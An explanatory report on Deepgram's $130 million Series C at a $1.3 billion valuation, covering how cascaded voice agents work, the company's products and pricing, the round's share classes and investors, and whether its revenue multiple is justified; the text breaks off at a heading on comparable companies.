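# Deepgram's $130 million funding round at a $1.3 billion valuation

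## What Deepgram sells and how a voice agent is built

Deepgram, a San Francisco company that sells speech recognition and speech generation to other businesses, announced on 13 January 2026 that it had raised $130 million at a $1.3 billion valuation. AVP, a firm that invests in technology companies in Europe and North America, led the round.

The round was a Series C. Young companies raise money by selling new shares to investors in successive rounds, and the larger rounds are by custom given letters, which have no legal meaning. A Series A usually goes to a company with early signs that customers will pay, a Series B to one whose sales are growing, and a Series C to one with a working business that wants to expand, for instance by entering new countries or buying other firms. Deepgram, which had already raised a Series A and a Series B, planned to do both and to release new models, Sophia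 reported for Reuters.

Deepgram sells its software through an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another, with a fixed form for the answers. Most people who talk to the software therefore never learn its name. A customer's program sends sound over the internet to Deepgram's computers and gets text back, or sends text and gets sound. Much of the January announcement concerned one use of this service, the voice agent, which is software that holds a spoken conversation with a person and can carry out tasks during it.

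### One call, step by step

A voice agent can answer a hospital's phone and arrange a patient's appointment. Developers usually build such agents in one of two ways, according to *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026). One is the cascaded system, which runs separate components in sequence. Speech-to-text transcribes what the caller says, a large language model (LLM, the kind of model behind ChatGPT) writes a reply, and text-to-speech reads the reply aloud. The system repeats these steps each time the caller speaks.

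Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), at Salesforce AI Research, built a hospital receptionist of this kind for a tutorial, using Deepgram's Nova-3 for speech-to-text. The sending program cuts the sound into 20-millisecond chunks and passes each one down a connection that stays open for the whole conversation, so the agent does not wait for a complete recording. Telephone audio contains 8,000 measurements of the sound wave per second, so a chunk from a phone line holds 160 measurements.

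Nova-3 starts transcribing immediately and returns two kinds of text. Partial transcripts change as more audio comes in and are mainly useful for on-screen display. Final transcripts do not change, and only these go to the language model. A separate signal indicates that the caller has stopped speaking. This is called turn detection, and Deepgram now sells a dedicated model for it.

The language model receives the transcript together with the conversation so far, the hospital's instructions and a list of functions it may use. This input doesn't include Doctor Lee's schedule, so the model first outputs a request to check availability instead of a reply to the caller. The agent's program checks the hospital's calendar, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model may then request a second function, such as booking the slot, and the process repeats until the model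 produces a reply. Qiu and colleagues gave their receptionist five functions: three for checking, booking and cancelling appointments, and two for looking up patients and doctors.

The language model produces its reply a word or part of a word at a time. A small piece of code called the sentence buffer collects these fragments until it has a whole sentence, then sends it to text-to-speech. It has to ignore full stops that don't end a sentence, such as the one in "Dr." or the point in a decimal number. Text-to-speech can then speak the first sentence while the language model is still writing the second. Most of the speed comes from this overlap. By the tutorial's rough figures, if each of the three stages waits for the previous one to finish, the total is 400 + 800 + 400 = 1,600 milliseconds. With overlap, the caller waits only for the transcript, the first sentence and the first bit of sound,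 or about 400 + 300 + 200 = 900 milliseconds.

### Delay and errors

That wait, from the end of a person's speech to the system's response, is called latency. In human conversation, the most common gap between speakers across ten languages is 0 to 200 milliseconds, according to earlier research cited by Popoca Moran and colleagues. Scott Stephenson, Deepgram's chief executive, gave a looser limit of 500 milliseconds in an interview for SiliconANGLE's *Real-time voice AI unicorn Deepgram raises $130M to streamline human-to-machine interactions* (2026).

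Latency figures from different sources are often not comparable. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, states that "reported latency is meaningful only when its endpoints are clear." The Salesforce tutorial's headline result is 755 milliseconds to the first sound, which is the sum of 296 for the language model to start, 143 to complete a sentence and 316 for the voice, with no time included for speech recognition. Qiu and colleagues timed recognition separately, at a median of 337 to 509 milliseconds, and their agent waits for 700 milliseconds of silence before it treats the caller as finished. A real caller would therefore have waited well over a second. Popoca Moran and colleagues avoided the problem by timing their agents from the listener's end. They found that the delays two popular software frameworks reported for themselves were 9% and 22% shorter than the listener's actual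 wait.

For accuracy the usual measure is the word error rate (WER). It adds up the wrong words, the missing words and the extra words in a transcript, and divides the total by the number of words in the correct text:

WER = (wrong + missing + extra) / words in the correct text

For example, a caller might say "I would like to see Doctor Lee on Tuesday morning", which is ten words. If the transcript reads "I would like see Doctor Lee on a Thursday morning", one word is missing ("to"), one is extra ("a") and one is wrong ("Thursday"), so the rate is 3/10, or 30%. All three errors count the same, although the first two are harmless and the third sends the patient in on the wrong day. A low rate can therefore hide serious mistakes in names, dates and sums of money.

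### One model in place of three

The other way to build a voice agent is with a speech-to-speech model, such as OpenAI's GPT-Live, which takes in audio and produces audio without separate text stages. It can respond to things that a transcript leaves out, such as a whisper or a second person talking in the room. When Deepgram (2026) introduced a protocol in October for passing this information between stages, it conceded that cascades lose it. Some speech-to-speech models can also listen while they speak. Developers give up control, however, because they can't observe or adjust what happens between the audio input and output, whereas in a cascade they can choose, measure and replace each part. In *Giving a Voice to AI Agents*, Stephenson (2024) argued for separate stages using the example of a bank, which might spend heavily on precise speech recognition, use a small language model because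 the tasks are few, and insist on one calm voice. Stephenson sells separate stages and so benefits from this argument, but the evidence supports part of it. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen voice agents on simulated calls to an electricity company's billing line. Speech-to-speech models completed the most calls, and cascades assembled from separate parts cost the least per call.

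### What Deepgram makes and what it leaves to others

Deepgram (2026) listed five products in its funding announcement. Nova-3 is its general speech-to-text model. Flux, which the company released in October 2025, is a speech-to-text model built for voice agents. Deepgram's *Introducing Flux* (2025) explains that the same model transcribes the words and detects whether the speaker has finished. Aura-2 is a text-to-speech model. The Voice Agent API joins the stages into a working agent. Saga is an application that Deepgram markets as a "Voice OS".

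Deepgram has since added a second family of voices, Flux TTS, which its documentation page *TTS models* gives as the default for new agents. The name Flux now refers to both a speech recognition model and a text-to-speech model.

The Voice Agent API is the closest Deepgram product to a finished agent. The customer's program sends the caller's audio and receives the agent's audio over one connection. Deepgram handles turn detection, function calls and barge-in, which is when a caller starts speaking while the agent is talking. The customer writes the instructions and supplies the functions. According to Deepgram's *One Voice Agent API for the whole conversation*, the price starts at 7.5 cents a minute with a language model and a voice included, and falls to as little as 5 cents for customers who bring their own.

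Deepgram's *Configure the Voice Agent* divides the settings into "listen", "think" and "speak". Customers can use other suppliers for "think" and "speak", but not for "listen".

| Stage | Deepgram's own models | Outside models allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Listen (speech-to-text) | Nova-3, Flux | None |
| Think (language model) | Two, in early access only | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Groq, Amazon Bedrock, or a customer's own |
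| Speak (text-to-speech) | Aura-2, Flux TTS | ElevenLabs, Cartesia, OpenAI, Amazon Polly |

The language model in the middle row decides what the agent says and does, and in agents that answer real calls it still comes from another company. "We are not trying to build a know-it-all LLM," Stephenson said in ChannelBuzz.ca's *Deepgram launches Flux Conversational Speech Recognition Model for real-time voice agents* (2025), though he did want to build a "conversationalist" one. A year later, Deepgram's *LLM models* offered selected customers two of the company's own models but warned against using them for live traffic. One is a version of PhoneLLM, which came from Daily, the company Deepgram agreed to buy in October 2026. Daily's *PhoneLLM Alpha 1* describes the first version as a further-trained Nvidia model.

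Whether that matters depends on which part of a voice agent is hardest to build. Qiu and colleagues argue that it is the language model, with its reasoning and functions, and that the voice is a layer for input and output. If they are right, Deepgram sells the easier parts. The results of Meyer and colleagues are some evidence against this view. Six of their fourteen agents used the same language model, instructions and functions, but completed between 17.3% and 36.4% of calls. Something other than the language model caused the difference, although the test could not isolate which part.

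Deepgram has also worked on the rival design. In *Deepgram Achieves Key Milestone ...*, Rangnath (2025) announced a model that used no text at any stage. The five products of January 2026 did not include such a model. The funding announcement advertises "speech-to-speech" capabilities, but the Voice Agent API, which takes in and returns audio, uses text in between.

Businesses that want to self-host, which means running a supplier's model on their own machines instead of in the supplier's cloud, have had a practical reason to stay with cascades. Deepgram allows self-hosting for its speech models and turn detection. When Qiu and colleagues self-hosted Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, a leading open speech-to-speech model, it took about 146 seconds to produce any sound, compared with 0.7 seconds for the cloud version. They attributed the delay to the software available for running the model, not to the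 model's design, so the obstacle may not last.

### How the company began

Stephenson, Adam Sypniewski and Noah Shutty, three physicists from the University of Michigan, founded Deepgram in 2015, according to a speaker biography from the conference organizer AI Engineer. Deepgram's own timeline dates the founding to 18 August and the first outside funding to 2016. The company also went through Y Combinator in 2016, which gives start-ups cash and advice in return for a small stake.

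Stephenson told the story in *Deepgram’s product-market fit journey* (2024), a podcast interview by Unusual Ventures. As a graduate student, he helped build a dark matter detector deep underground in China. The work mostly involved using machine learning to pick faint signals out of digitized waveforms, and sound recordings are also digitized waveforms. While the detector gathered data, the team made small devices that recorded their own lives all day. They soon had thousands of hours of audio and no good way to search it.

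They wanted a product that used end-to-end deep learning, in which one neural network learns from examples to convert sound directly to text, instead of a chain of separately designed programs. They found none, so they wrote to the speech teams at Google and Microsoft to ask for early access to whatever those companies were building. Both teams met with them and, in Stephenson's words, "basically laughed us out of the room" because they thought language was too complicated for the method. This account comes from one side, some nine years later, and it flatters the founders.

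The interview matches the other accounts on the main points, but some details are harder to reconcile. Stephenson recalls "just two founders sitting in a room" in the early days, without naming them, while the biography lists three. He also says the company did not try to charge anyone for about three years, but the timeline lists a first customer, iCracked, in 2016. Both can be true only if iCracked was one of the dozen or so early users who paid nothing.

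The founders first tried products for the public, including a search engine for speech in YouTube videos, but gave them up because they expected Google to crush anything that depended on its platform. They decided to supply other companies instead and compete on accuracy, latency and cost. Their early customers were mostly call centres, which wanted transcripts of ten thousand or more calls a day so that managers could check whether staff were keeping to the script. These customers had no plans to let software answer the phone.

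## The terms of the round and who invested

Deepgram announced the size of the round, the valuation and the names of most of the investors. It did not publish the share price, the rights that came with the shares, how much each investor paid, whether AVP received a board seat, or whether founders and employees sold their own shares. Outsiders can still work out part of this, because a company that creates a new class of shares has to file a certificate of incorporation that lists the classes and their rights. Forge and Nasdaq Private Market, which run markets for shares in private companies, also list Deepgram's classes.

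### How much of the company the money bought

If the $1.3 billion valuation is post-money, meaning it includes the $130 million raised, Deepgram was worth $1.17 billion before the round, and the new shares are 10% of the company (130/1,300). If it is pre-money, meaning it excludes that cash, Deepgram was worth $1.43 billion afterwards, and the new shares are about 9.1% (130/1,430).

In both cases, the round dilutes shareholders who bought no new shares, meaning they now own a smaller percentage of the company. If $1.3 billion is the post-money valuation, a 5% stake shrinks to 4.5%. The stake is still worth $58.5 million immediately after the round, which is 5% of the $1,170 million valuation before the investment and 4.5% of the $1,300 million valuation after it.

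Deepgram did not say whether the $1.3 billion valuation was pre-money or post-money, and neither did Sophia's report for Reuters. Forge's *Deepgram stock* labels the figure post-money. Sacra, a research firm that estimates the finances of private companies, writes that Deepgram was valued at $1.3 billion "following" the round, which also suggests a post-money figure. Companies usually announce post-money valuations because they are larger.

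Forge's share counts, however, fit a post-money valuation badly. Forge gives a price of $18.43 for the main new class, and $1,300 million divided by $18.43 is 70.5 million shares. Subtracting the 8.5 million Series C shares leaves 62 million before the round. But Forge's figures for the previous round, in 2022, imply 68.4 million, so the count would have fallen by more than six million, when share counts normally rise between rounds as employees receive stock. If the $1.3 billion is pre-money, there were 70.5 million shares before the round, a small rise since 2022, as expected. This evidence is weak, because Forge's valuations are estimates and an error of about a tenth in the 2022 figure would remove the conflict. Post-money is still the better guess, but no source settles the question.

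### Two prices in one round

Forge lists two classes of Series C shares. Investors bought 6,822,007 Series C-1 shares at $18.43 each, for $125.76 million, and 1,720,543 Series C-2 shares at $10.12 each, 45% less than the C-1 price, for $17.41 million. The total is $143.2 million, about $13 million more than the $130 million Deepgram announced. Nasdaq Private Market's *Deepgram Stock* lists $130 million for C-1 and $13 million for C-2, which add up to almost the same total.

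Neither firm explains the discount. One likely reason is that the C-2 holders invested earlier, through a convertible note or a similar contract that turns into shares at the next round, at a lower price that rewards the investor for going first. Deepgram seems to have done this before. Forge lists five small classes of shares from the company's first funding in 2016, at prices from $0.35 to $0.89. Nasdaq Private Market dates the same five classes to September 2019, the same day as the main Series A shares, which cost $1.01 by Forge's figures. The early backers apparently paid in 2016 and received their shares three years later. If the C-2 shares have a similar origin, Deepgram received some or all of that $17 million before the round. Counting both classes, the Series C makes up about 12% of the company on the post-money reading, instead of 10%.

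According to Forge, both classes carry a "1x non-participating" liquidation preference. If another company buys Deepgram, each Series C investor can either get back what they paid or join the other owners in splitting the price equally across all shares. In a $600 million sale, an equal split would give every share about $8.51. The Series C investors would instead take back their $143 million, roughly twice what they would get from the split, leaving the other owners about $7.37 a share. In a sale well above $1.3 billion, the preference makes no difference because the investors earn more from the equal split.

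These terms are mild. Investors sometimes agree to a high valuation only in return for stronger protection, such as a right to twice their money back, and the headline price then overstates the company's value. Forge lists the same 1x terms for every class Deepgram has issued since 2016, so there is no sign that its investors made such a trade.

Even so, the $1.3 billion comes from multiplying the price of a protected share by the total number of shares, including the unprotected common shares that employees usually hold. In December 2025 a broker's listing, Gracia Group's *Deepgram*, offered 49,230 common shares for $196,920, or $4 each. It gave the last round's price as $5.54, which was the 2022 price. Nasdaq Private Market dates the Series C to 4 December, nearly six weeks before the announcement. If that date is right, the listing, which the broker updated on 29 December, asked less than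 a quarter of the price per share that the new investors had just agreed to pay. The seller may well not have known about the round. A single offer is poor evidence of what common shares are worth, but it suggests how little a small shareholder in a private company may know.

Start-ups often let employees and other holders sell shares soon after a funding round, according to Carta's *Tender-offer activity reaches a four-year high*. Deepgram has not disclosed whether it did so. The new shares Forge counts could account for the whole $130 million, so the money probably went to the company and not to earlier shareholders.

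### Earlier rounds and the conflicting totals

The Series C raised more than all of Deepgram's earlier rounds combined. The amounts below are the rounded figures Deepgram and the press gave at the time. The prices and valuations come from Forge.

| Round | Announced | Amount | Price per share | Estimated valuation | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 2016 | $1.8 million | $0.35 to $0.89 | $14 million | Not named |
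| Series A | March 2020 | $12 million | $1.01 | $51 million | Wing |
| Series B | February 2021 | $25 million | $2.42 | $155 million | Tiger Global |
| Series B extension | November 2022 | $47 million | $5.54 | $379 million | Madrona |
| Series C | January 2026 | $130 million | $18.43 and $10.12 | $1.3 billion | AVP |

The amounts add up to $215.8 million, which matches the total in ZoomInfo's *How Much Did Deepgram Raise?* and the "over USD 215m" in Slator's *Multilingual AI Voice LTP Deepgram Raises USD 130m in Series C*. Forge's total is higher, at $230 million. About $13 million of the difference comes from the two Series C classes and another $1 million from unrounded amounts in earlier rounds. Clay's *How Much Did Deepgram Raise?* (2025) gives $132.8 million for the rounds before the Series C, which add up to only $85.8 million. The gap is exactly $47 million, the size of the 2022 extension,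 so Clay seems to have counted that extension twice.

The extension brought the Series B to $72 million, which Deepgram called the largest Series B of any speech AI company. Nasdaq Private Market splits the extension into $17 million in October 2021 and $30 million in November 2022, while Forge lists one price for all of it. If both are right, investors in late 2022 paid a price set thirteen months earlier, before the 2022 fall in technology shares, and the $379 million valuation may reflect the stronger market of 2021. Unusual Ventures, in the introduction to its April 2024 interview with Stephenson, put the last valuation only at "over $250M". The share price is a firmer basis for comparison because it doesn't depend on an estimate of how many shares exist. It rose from $5.54 to $18.43, a factor of 3.3, between the last two rounds.

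### AVP and the returning funds

AVP was formerly AXA Venture Partners, the investment arm of the French insurer AXA. Its managers bought it out and renamed it Atlantic Vantage Point. AXA remains a main investor in AVP's €1.5 billion growth fund, and AXA's deputy chief executive still chairs AVP's board, Global Venturing reported. Another main investor in the fund is the European Investment Fund, an EU body that backs investment funds. According to Coverager's *AVP rebrands following MBO*, the European Investment Fund's money is part of the European Tech Champions Initiative, a programme to strengthen funding for Europe's larger technology companies. AVP has not disclosed which of its funds bought the Deepgram shares, so it is unclear whether any of this public money went to Deepgram, which is based in San Francisco.

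Deepgram said it chose AVP for its experience in helping companies grow worldwide and its ability to support expansion in Europe. AVP has a team that helps the companies it invests in find contacts and customers in new markets. It has also invested in more than 60 funds run by other firms since 2016, which gives it a wide network. The value of AVP's help is hard to judge from outside.

Having an outside lead also gives the price some credibility. Funds value their old shares at the latest round's price, so existing investors gain on paper when a new round is expensive. Wing, for example, led the Series A at $1.01 a share, and the Series C price is 18 times that. As far as has been reported, AVP held no Deepgram shares before this round, so it had no such reason to accept a high price.

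Existing investors have reasons to buy again that newcomers lack. A fund that owns 10% of Deepgram must buy 10% of the new shares, about $13 million worth, to stay at 10%. Its managers also know the company's accounts better. Wing, Tiger Global and Madrona, which had each led an earlier round, took part. So did Alkeon, which had supplied much of the money in 2022, along with Y Combinator and funds managed by BlackRock. Deepgram wrote that "all major existing investors" had joined. Its list, which may be incomplete, does not include the chipmaker Nvidia, an investor in the Series A and both parts of the Series B.

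### Customers and universities as shareholders

Investing is not the main business of Twilio, SAP, or the parent companies of ServiceNow Ventures and Citi Ventures. Such companies often buy a small stake in a supplier to learn about a technology early or influence it.

Twilio has the clearest interest in Deepgram. It sells businesses tools for handling calls and messages, and uses Deepgram's speech recognition in its service for building voice agents. SAP and ServiceNow sell software that large companies use to run their daily operations, and might one day want to let people use it by voice. Biometric Update noted in 2022 that Citigroup, the bank that owns Citi Ventures, has had "its own voice recognition ambitions". Deepgram's announcement described only Twilio as a user of its products.

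Citi Ventures took part in the Series B in February 2021, as Lavine reported for Global Venturing at the time, and SAP had been an investor since the Series A, according to Biometric Update's *Deepgram secures $12M to expand speech recognition tech accuracy*. Sophia and Sacra both mistakenly listed Citi Ventures as a new investor, and Sacra did the same with SAP. The announcement's loose wording makes the error easy. In this group, only Twilio and ServiceNow appear to have been new.

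For Deepgram, the main benefit of a shareholder like Twilio is access to customers. Twilio has many business clients, and each one that builds a voice agent with Twilio's tools may bring Deepgram revenue without any work by Deepgram's own salespeople. Twilio's investment is also better informed than most, because its engineers have used the product. And because Twilio builds on Deepgram's software, it has a good reason to help keep Deepgram in business.

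One drawback of Twilio's investment is that when a Twilio vice president praised Deepgram in the funding announcement, he or she was speaking for a part-owner. The fees Twilio pays are also weaker evidence of demand than fees from a company with no stake, since some of its investment could in effect come back to Deepgram as sales. Deepgram has not published how much Twilio invested or how much it pays in fees. Twilio's competitors may also be uneasy about its stake. Deepgram's customers include Amazon Connect, a call-centre service that competes with Twilio's own, and Amazon might not want a rival to learn how much speech recognition it buys or what it plans to build. Whether Twilio could learn this depends on what information its shares entitle it to, which is not public.

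These concerns are less serious because the stakes are probably small. Forge lists 17 investors in the Series C. If they had split a 10% holding equally, each would own about 0.6% of Deepgram, and AVP, as lead, presumably took much more than an equal share. Twilio would therefore have almost no voting power. Purely financial investors can have conflicts too. For example, Tiger Global also held a stake in Daily, which Deepgram later agreed to buy.

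The University of Michigan and Columbia University also invested, and Stanford University already held shares. Universities generally invest to fund their own budgets, and Deepgram gave no other reason for these investments. Michigan already had ties to Deepgram. The company's three founders came from the university, and it has an office in Ann Arbor, where the university is based, according to Built In SF.

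### In-Q-Tel

In-Q-Tel is a non-profit investor, established in 1999, that helps American government agencies get new technology. Sophia called it the CIA's venture capital arm, though it is separate from the agency. Washington Technology's *In-Q-Tel backs speech recognition outfit* (2020) linked it to the intelligence community as a whole. In slides for an investor panel, In-Q-Tel (2024) described its mission as finding and using commercial technologies for the "National Security Community", without naming any agency.

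According to the slides, In-Q-Tel invests alongside ordinary venture capital firms and does not take control. It may ask for information about the company and for a board observer, who attends meetings but has no vote. When it only buys shares, it spends between $250,000 and $500,000. It can also combine an investment with a "work program", in which the company does development or testing that government users need, for up to $3 million in all. Even $3 million would be only 2.3% of Deepgram's round, so knowing that In-Q-Tel invested is very little help in working out where the $130 million came from.

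In-Q-Tel first backed Deepgram in June 2020, on undisclosed terms. The deal probably combined investment with technology development, since Stephenson (2024) called it a "strategic investment and technology development agreement" in *Deepgram Enters Strategic Investment Agreement with In-Q-Tel*, a post that first appeared in 2020 and now has a later date. In the same post, George Hoyem, a managing partner at In-Q-Tel, said it was interested because Deepgram could train models for unusual recording conditions, where he thought consumer products such as Apple's Siri did worse, and could add a new variant of a language from a fairly small number of recordings. Both abilities would be useful to an agency that collects poor-quality audio in dialects most commercial products ignore, though Hoyem did not describe any such use.

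Forge lists Hoyem as a member of Deepgram's board, but Nasdaq Private Market's list of directors omits him. In-Q-Tel's stated practice suggests he may be an observer. Neither list includes anyone from AVP, but both could be out of date.

The 2020 agreement allowed In-Q-Tel's partner agencies to use Deepgram's software, and *US Intelligence-Backed VC Firm In-Q-Tel Invests in Speech Tech Startup Deepgram* (2020) reported that they would start with tests. Deepgram names NASA, a civilian agency, as a customer, but Deepgram and In-Q-Tel have not disclosed which intelligence agencies tried the software, whether any kept it, what they transcribed or what they paid. In-Q-Tel invested again in 2021, 2022 and 2026. That would be odd if the tests had failed badly, but it may have invested only to keep its share from shrinking.

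Some customers, especially outside the United States, may dislike that In-Q-Tel, a shareholder in their supplier, is so close to American intelligence. An investor's information rights normally cover financial accounts and business plans, not customers' recordings, and the published terms don't give In-Q-Tel access to audio. Customers who are still worried can self-host Deepgram's software.

### Why Deepgram raised money

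By its own account, Deepgram did not need the money to stay in business. In January 2025 it announced that it had ended 2024 "cash-flow positive", meaning that more cash came in than went out. Stephenson has also said that the company was not looking for funding.

A company can have positive cash flow without making a profit. Deepgram, for instance, sells prepaid credits, so it receives some cash before it does the work. It has not published accounts that would show how large the surplus was or whether it lasted through 2025. Still, the claim of positive cash flow fits the terms of the round. A company that doesn't need new money can turn down harsh conditions, and Deepgram gave its new investors no more protection than its old ones. Stephenson told Slator that the talks with investors were "very different" from those of a typical young AI company, because Deepgram already had large business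 customers.

Most of his reasons for raising anyway involve spending a lot before any revenue comes back. Besides new models and acquisitions, he told Reuters about plans to enter markets in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, support more languages and make "large compute purchases". He told Slator about plans to put computers in more parts of the world so that responses arrive faster. Hardware is probably a large part of the cost. Biometric Update reported in 2020 that Deepgram ran its service on its own machines because the margins were better. A company that does this has to buy machines before the customers who will use them have paid anything, and a modest yearly surplus may not cover that. Deepgram has not published how it planned to divide the money among these uses.

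Timing may also have mattered. More than three years had passed since the previous round, and investors were keen on voice AI, which Stephenson told Reuters had "gone mainstream in the last year." Deepgram could raise $130 million at $18.43 a share by selling about a tenth of the company, whereas raising the same sum at the 2022 price of $5.54 would have taken more than 23 million new shares, or roughly a quarter of the company.

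## What the $1.3 billion price rests on

The Series C investors valued Deepgram at about 22 times its annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve), so they were paying mostly for future sales. The price makes sense only if revenue keeps growing fast and Deepgram retains a large part of it after paying for the computers that run its service.

### What customers pay

Deepgram charges mostly by the length of the audio, measured to the second. In December 2026, Deepgram's *Pricing* listed three plans. On the first, a customer gets $200 in free credit, enough for about 700 hours of transcription, and then pays the list price. On the Growth plan, a customer pays at least $4,000 a year in advance for a discount of "up to 20%", though the discount on live transcription is closer to 12%. Enterprise customers negotiate a price that falls as they commit to more audio, and only they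 can self-host. Deepgram does not publish these contracts, but large customers probably pay less than the list prices below.

| Product | List price per minute |
|---|---|
| Live transcription with Nova-3, one language | 0.48 cents |
| Live transcription with Flux, English | 0.65 cents |
| Full voice agent | 7.5 cents |
| Voice agent, customer brings the language model | 6.5 cents |
| Voice agent, customer brings the voice | 5.6 cents |
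| Voice agent, customer brings both | 5.0 cents |

A ten-minute call brings Deepgram 4.8 cents if the customer buys only Nova-3 transcription, and 75 cents, nearly 16 times as much, if it buys the whole agent. The agent brings in between 11 and 12 times as much as Flux. When live transcription with Nova-3 cost 0.77 cents a minute, a price Sacra still gives, the agent brought in about ten times as much as Nova-3.

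Deepgram labels the new transcription prices promotional. The promotion has run since at least 3 May 2026, when xpay, a site that rates how easily AI agents can buy software, recorded the same price of 0.48 cents.

The agent's price covers more costs, including the language model. The discounts in the table roughly show how the 7.5 cents divides up. Customers save 1 cent a minute by bringing their own language model and 1.9 cents by bringing their own voice. Those who bring both still pay 5 cents, although Flux transcription alone costs 0.65 cents. The remaining 4.35 cents pays for running the conversation: keeping the connection open, handling interruptions and passing data between the stages. This is the largest part of the price and probably a profitable one, because most of the heavy computing happens elsewhere. But customers with good engineers can do the same job with free software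 such as Pipecat, a framework for building voice agents.

Customers who only want transcripts pay more if they add extra features. Labelling who is speaking adds 0.2 cents a minute, and so does removing sensitive details such as card numbers. A call centre that wants both pays 0.88 cents a minute instead of 0.48.

### Revenue and the multiple

Sacra estimates that Deepgram's annualized revenue was $13 million at the end of 2023, $28 million at the end of 2024, $60 million at the end of 2025 and $100 million in August 2026. Revenue more than doubled in both 2024 and 2025, then grew by two thirds in under eight months, a slightly faster annual pace.

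Deepgram (2026) also published a figure for August, writing in a press release for its new voice model that it had passed $100 million in "annual recurring revenue". Stephenson repeated this in an interview with theCUBE. Sacra's estimate for the same month probably comes from that statement, so it isn't independent confirmation. No public figure supports the earlier estimates.

Many of Deepgram's customers pay for what they use and can use less next month, so its revenue is less "recurring" than that of a subscription business, where next month's revenue is largely settled in advance. An annualized figure of $100 million means Deepgram took in about $8.3 million in one month, which could have been unusually busy. The annualized figure is also well above the revenue earned in a full year. If revenue grew steadily during 2025, from an annualized $28 million to $60 million, Deepgram earned about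 $42 million that year, and the Series C price was 31 times that.

Investors usually divide a company's valuation by its annualized revenue. For the Series C, that multiple was about 22 ($1.3 billion / $60 million). Using August's annualized revenue of $100 million lowers it to 13, but this compares a January price with revenue from seven months later. The lower multiple shows how quickly Deepgram's revenue grew, but is little guide to what a new investor would have had to pay in August. At 22 times revenue, the company would have been worth $2.2 billion by then.

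The multiple seems to have fallen since the previous round. Forge valued the company at $379 million in November 2022, and Sacra's first revenue estimate, $13 million, is for more than a year later. If both estimates are about right, the 2022 investors paid at least 29 times revenue. On these figures, higher revenue accounts for the whole rise in the share price since then.

For an investor who buys at 22 times revenue to earn 25% a year for five years, Deepgram would have to be worth $1.3 billion × 1.25⁵ = $3.97 billion in early 2031. The revenue needed to support that value depends on the multiple that buyers will accept by then, and multiples tend to shrink as growth slows. According to Sacra, AlphaSense, a private company that sells search tools for financial research, was valued at 10.7 times revenue when it was growing at 40% a year. FactSet, a listed company that sells financial data,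 was valued at 4.2 times revenue when it was growing at 6.4%.

If Deepgram ends up with AlphaSense's multiple, it needs $371 million of revenue in 2031, or growth of 44% a year from $60 million. With FactSet's multiple, it needs $945 million, or growth of 74% a year. Issuing new shares would raise both requirements. Deepgram grew by 67% in the first seven and a half months of 2026, well ahead of both rates, but it would have to keep growing fast for years, and doubling revenue gets harder as a company grows.

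### How much of the revenue Deepgram keeps

A revenue multiple also depends on gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, such as computing and payments for other companies' models. Sacra puts Deepgram's gross margin at more than 85% in 2024. On $60 million of revenue, that leaves more than $51 million for everything else. Much of it must go to research and engineering, since Stephenson told theCUBE that 60% to 70% of the company works in research and development "in some way, shape, or form".

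The 85% margin dates from when Deepgram sold mostly transcription at higher prices, so it may no longer hold. If transcribing a minute cost Deepgram 15% of the old 0.77-cent price, and that cost has not changed, the margin at 0.48 cents is 76%. Cheaper chips or more efficient models could have cut the cost enough to keep the margin at 85%.

Voice agents probably have lower margins still, because Deepgram has to pay for the language model. But if Deepgram keeps only half of the 7.5 cents, it makes 3.75 cents a minute, about nine times the 0.41 cents it would make on transcription at an 85% margin. Its profits could therefore rise even as its margin falls. Deepgram has not published how much of its revenue comes from agents, the figure that would help most in judging whether the Series C was expensive.

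### The usage figures

Deepgram's announcements contain more numbers about usage than about money. In January 2025 Deepgram advertised "3.3x Annual Usage Growth Across the Past Four Years". This could mean that usage grew 3.3-fold every year, which is 3.3⁴ = 119-fold in total, or that it grew 3.3-fold over the whole period, which is only 35% a year.

Sacra takes the claim to mean yearly growth, and its estimate that revenue grew 2.15-fold in 2024 supports this. If usage grew 3.3-fold that year, Deepgram earned about a third less per unit of usage, which is plausible when prices are falling and large customers get discounts. If usage grew by only 35%, Deepgram earned nearly 60% more per unit, which is harder to believe. Still, Deepgram did not define "usage", which could mean minutes of audio or requests to its servers.

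In the same announcement, Deepgram said it had processed more than 50,000 years of audio, transcribed more than one trillion words and attracted more than 200,000 developers. All three figures reappeared unchanged in January 2026, when Deepgram announced the Series C, and again in August. The audio figure cannot have been current. With yearly growth of 3.3-fold, about 70% of the audio, or 35,000 years' worth, would have arrived in 2024. Even if Deepgram had processed no more audio in 2025 than in 2024, the total would have reached 85,000 years by the funding round. "More than 50,000" was still true, but it gave investors and customers no information about the latest year.

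The figures also imply an oddly slow rate of speech. One trillion words in 50,000 years of audio is about 38 words a minute, while people in conversation speak at about 150. Silence and hold music explain part of the gap, and another part may come from how Deepgram measures audio. Call centres often record the caller and the employee on separate channels, and Deepgram bills a ten-minute recording with two channels as twenty minutes. If it counts years of audio the same way, each channel is silent at least half the time on average.

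Fifty thousand years of audio is about 26 billion minutes. If revenue also roughly doubled each year before 2023, Deepgram had earned at most about $50 million in total by the end of 2024, or no more than 0.19 cents per minute of audio. That is well under half of today's cheapest list price for live transcription. Deepgram probably processed some of the audio for free, and it charges less for recordings than for live speech. Even so, large customers seem to pay far less than list price.

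Deepgram's developer count is weak evidence of demand because anyone can open an account without a credit card. LiveKit (2026), which sells software and network services for voice agents, also claims more than 200,000 developers, and Deepgram may count many of the same people.

Counts of paying customers would be better, but Deepgram keeps changing what it counts. It reported more than 400 "enterprise customers" in January 2025, more than 1,300 "organizations" in January 2026 and 1,400 in August. On the day of the August announcement, Stephenson spoke of more than 2,000 "products" built on Deepgram. One organization can have several products, and an organization that builds with Deepgram may be using free credit, so these figures can't be used to track growth in paying customers.

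Both counts are of "organizations," which makes them easier to compare. Between January and August, the count rose by about 8%, while annualized revenue rose by 67%. Average annualized revenue per organization rose from about $46,000 to $71,000, so most of the growth seems to have come from existing customers spending more. The customers Deepgram names include Sierra and Decagon, which sell customer-service agents to other businesses, and Vapi, which sells tools for building voice agents. When their sales grow, Deepgram's grow too, without a new contract. But a few such companies may account for a large part of Deepgram's revenue, and losing one would then reduce revenue significantly. Deepgram has not disclosed how much its biggest customers pay.

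### What investors paid for similar companies

Most voice companies are private and few publish their revenue, so the multiples below combine announced valuations with outside estimates.

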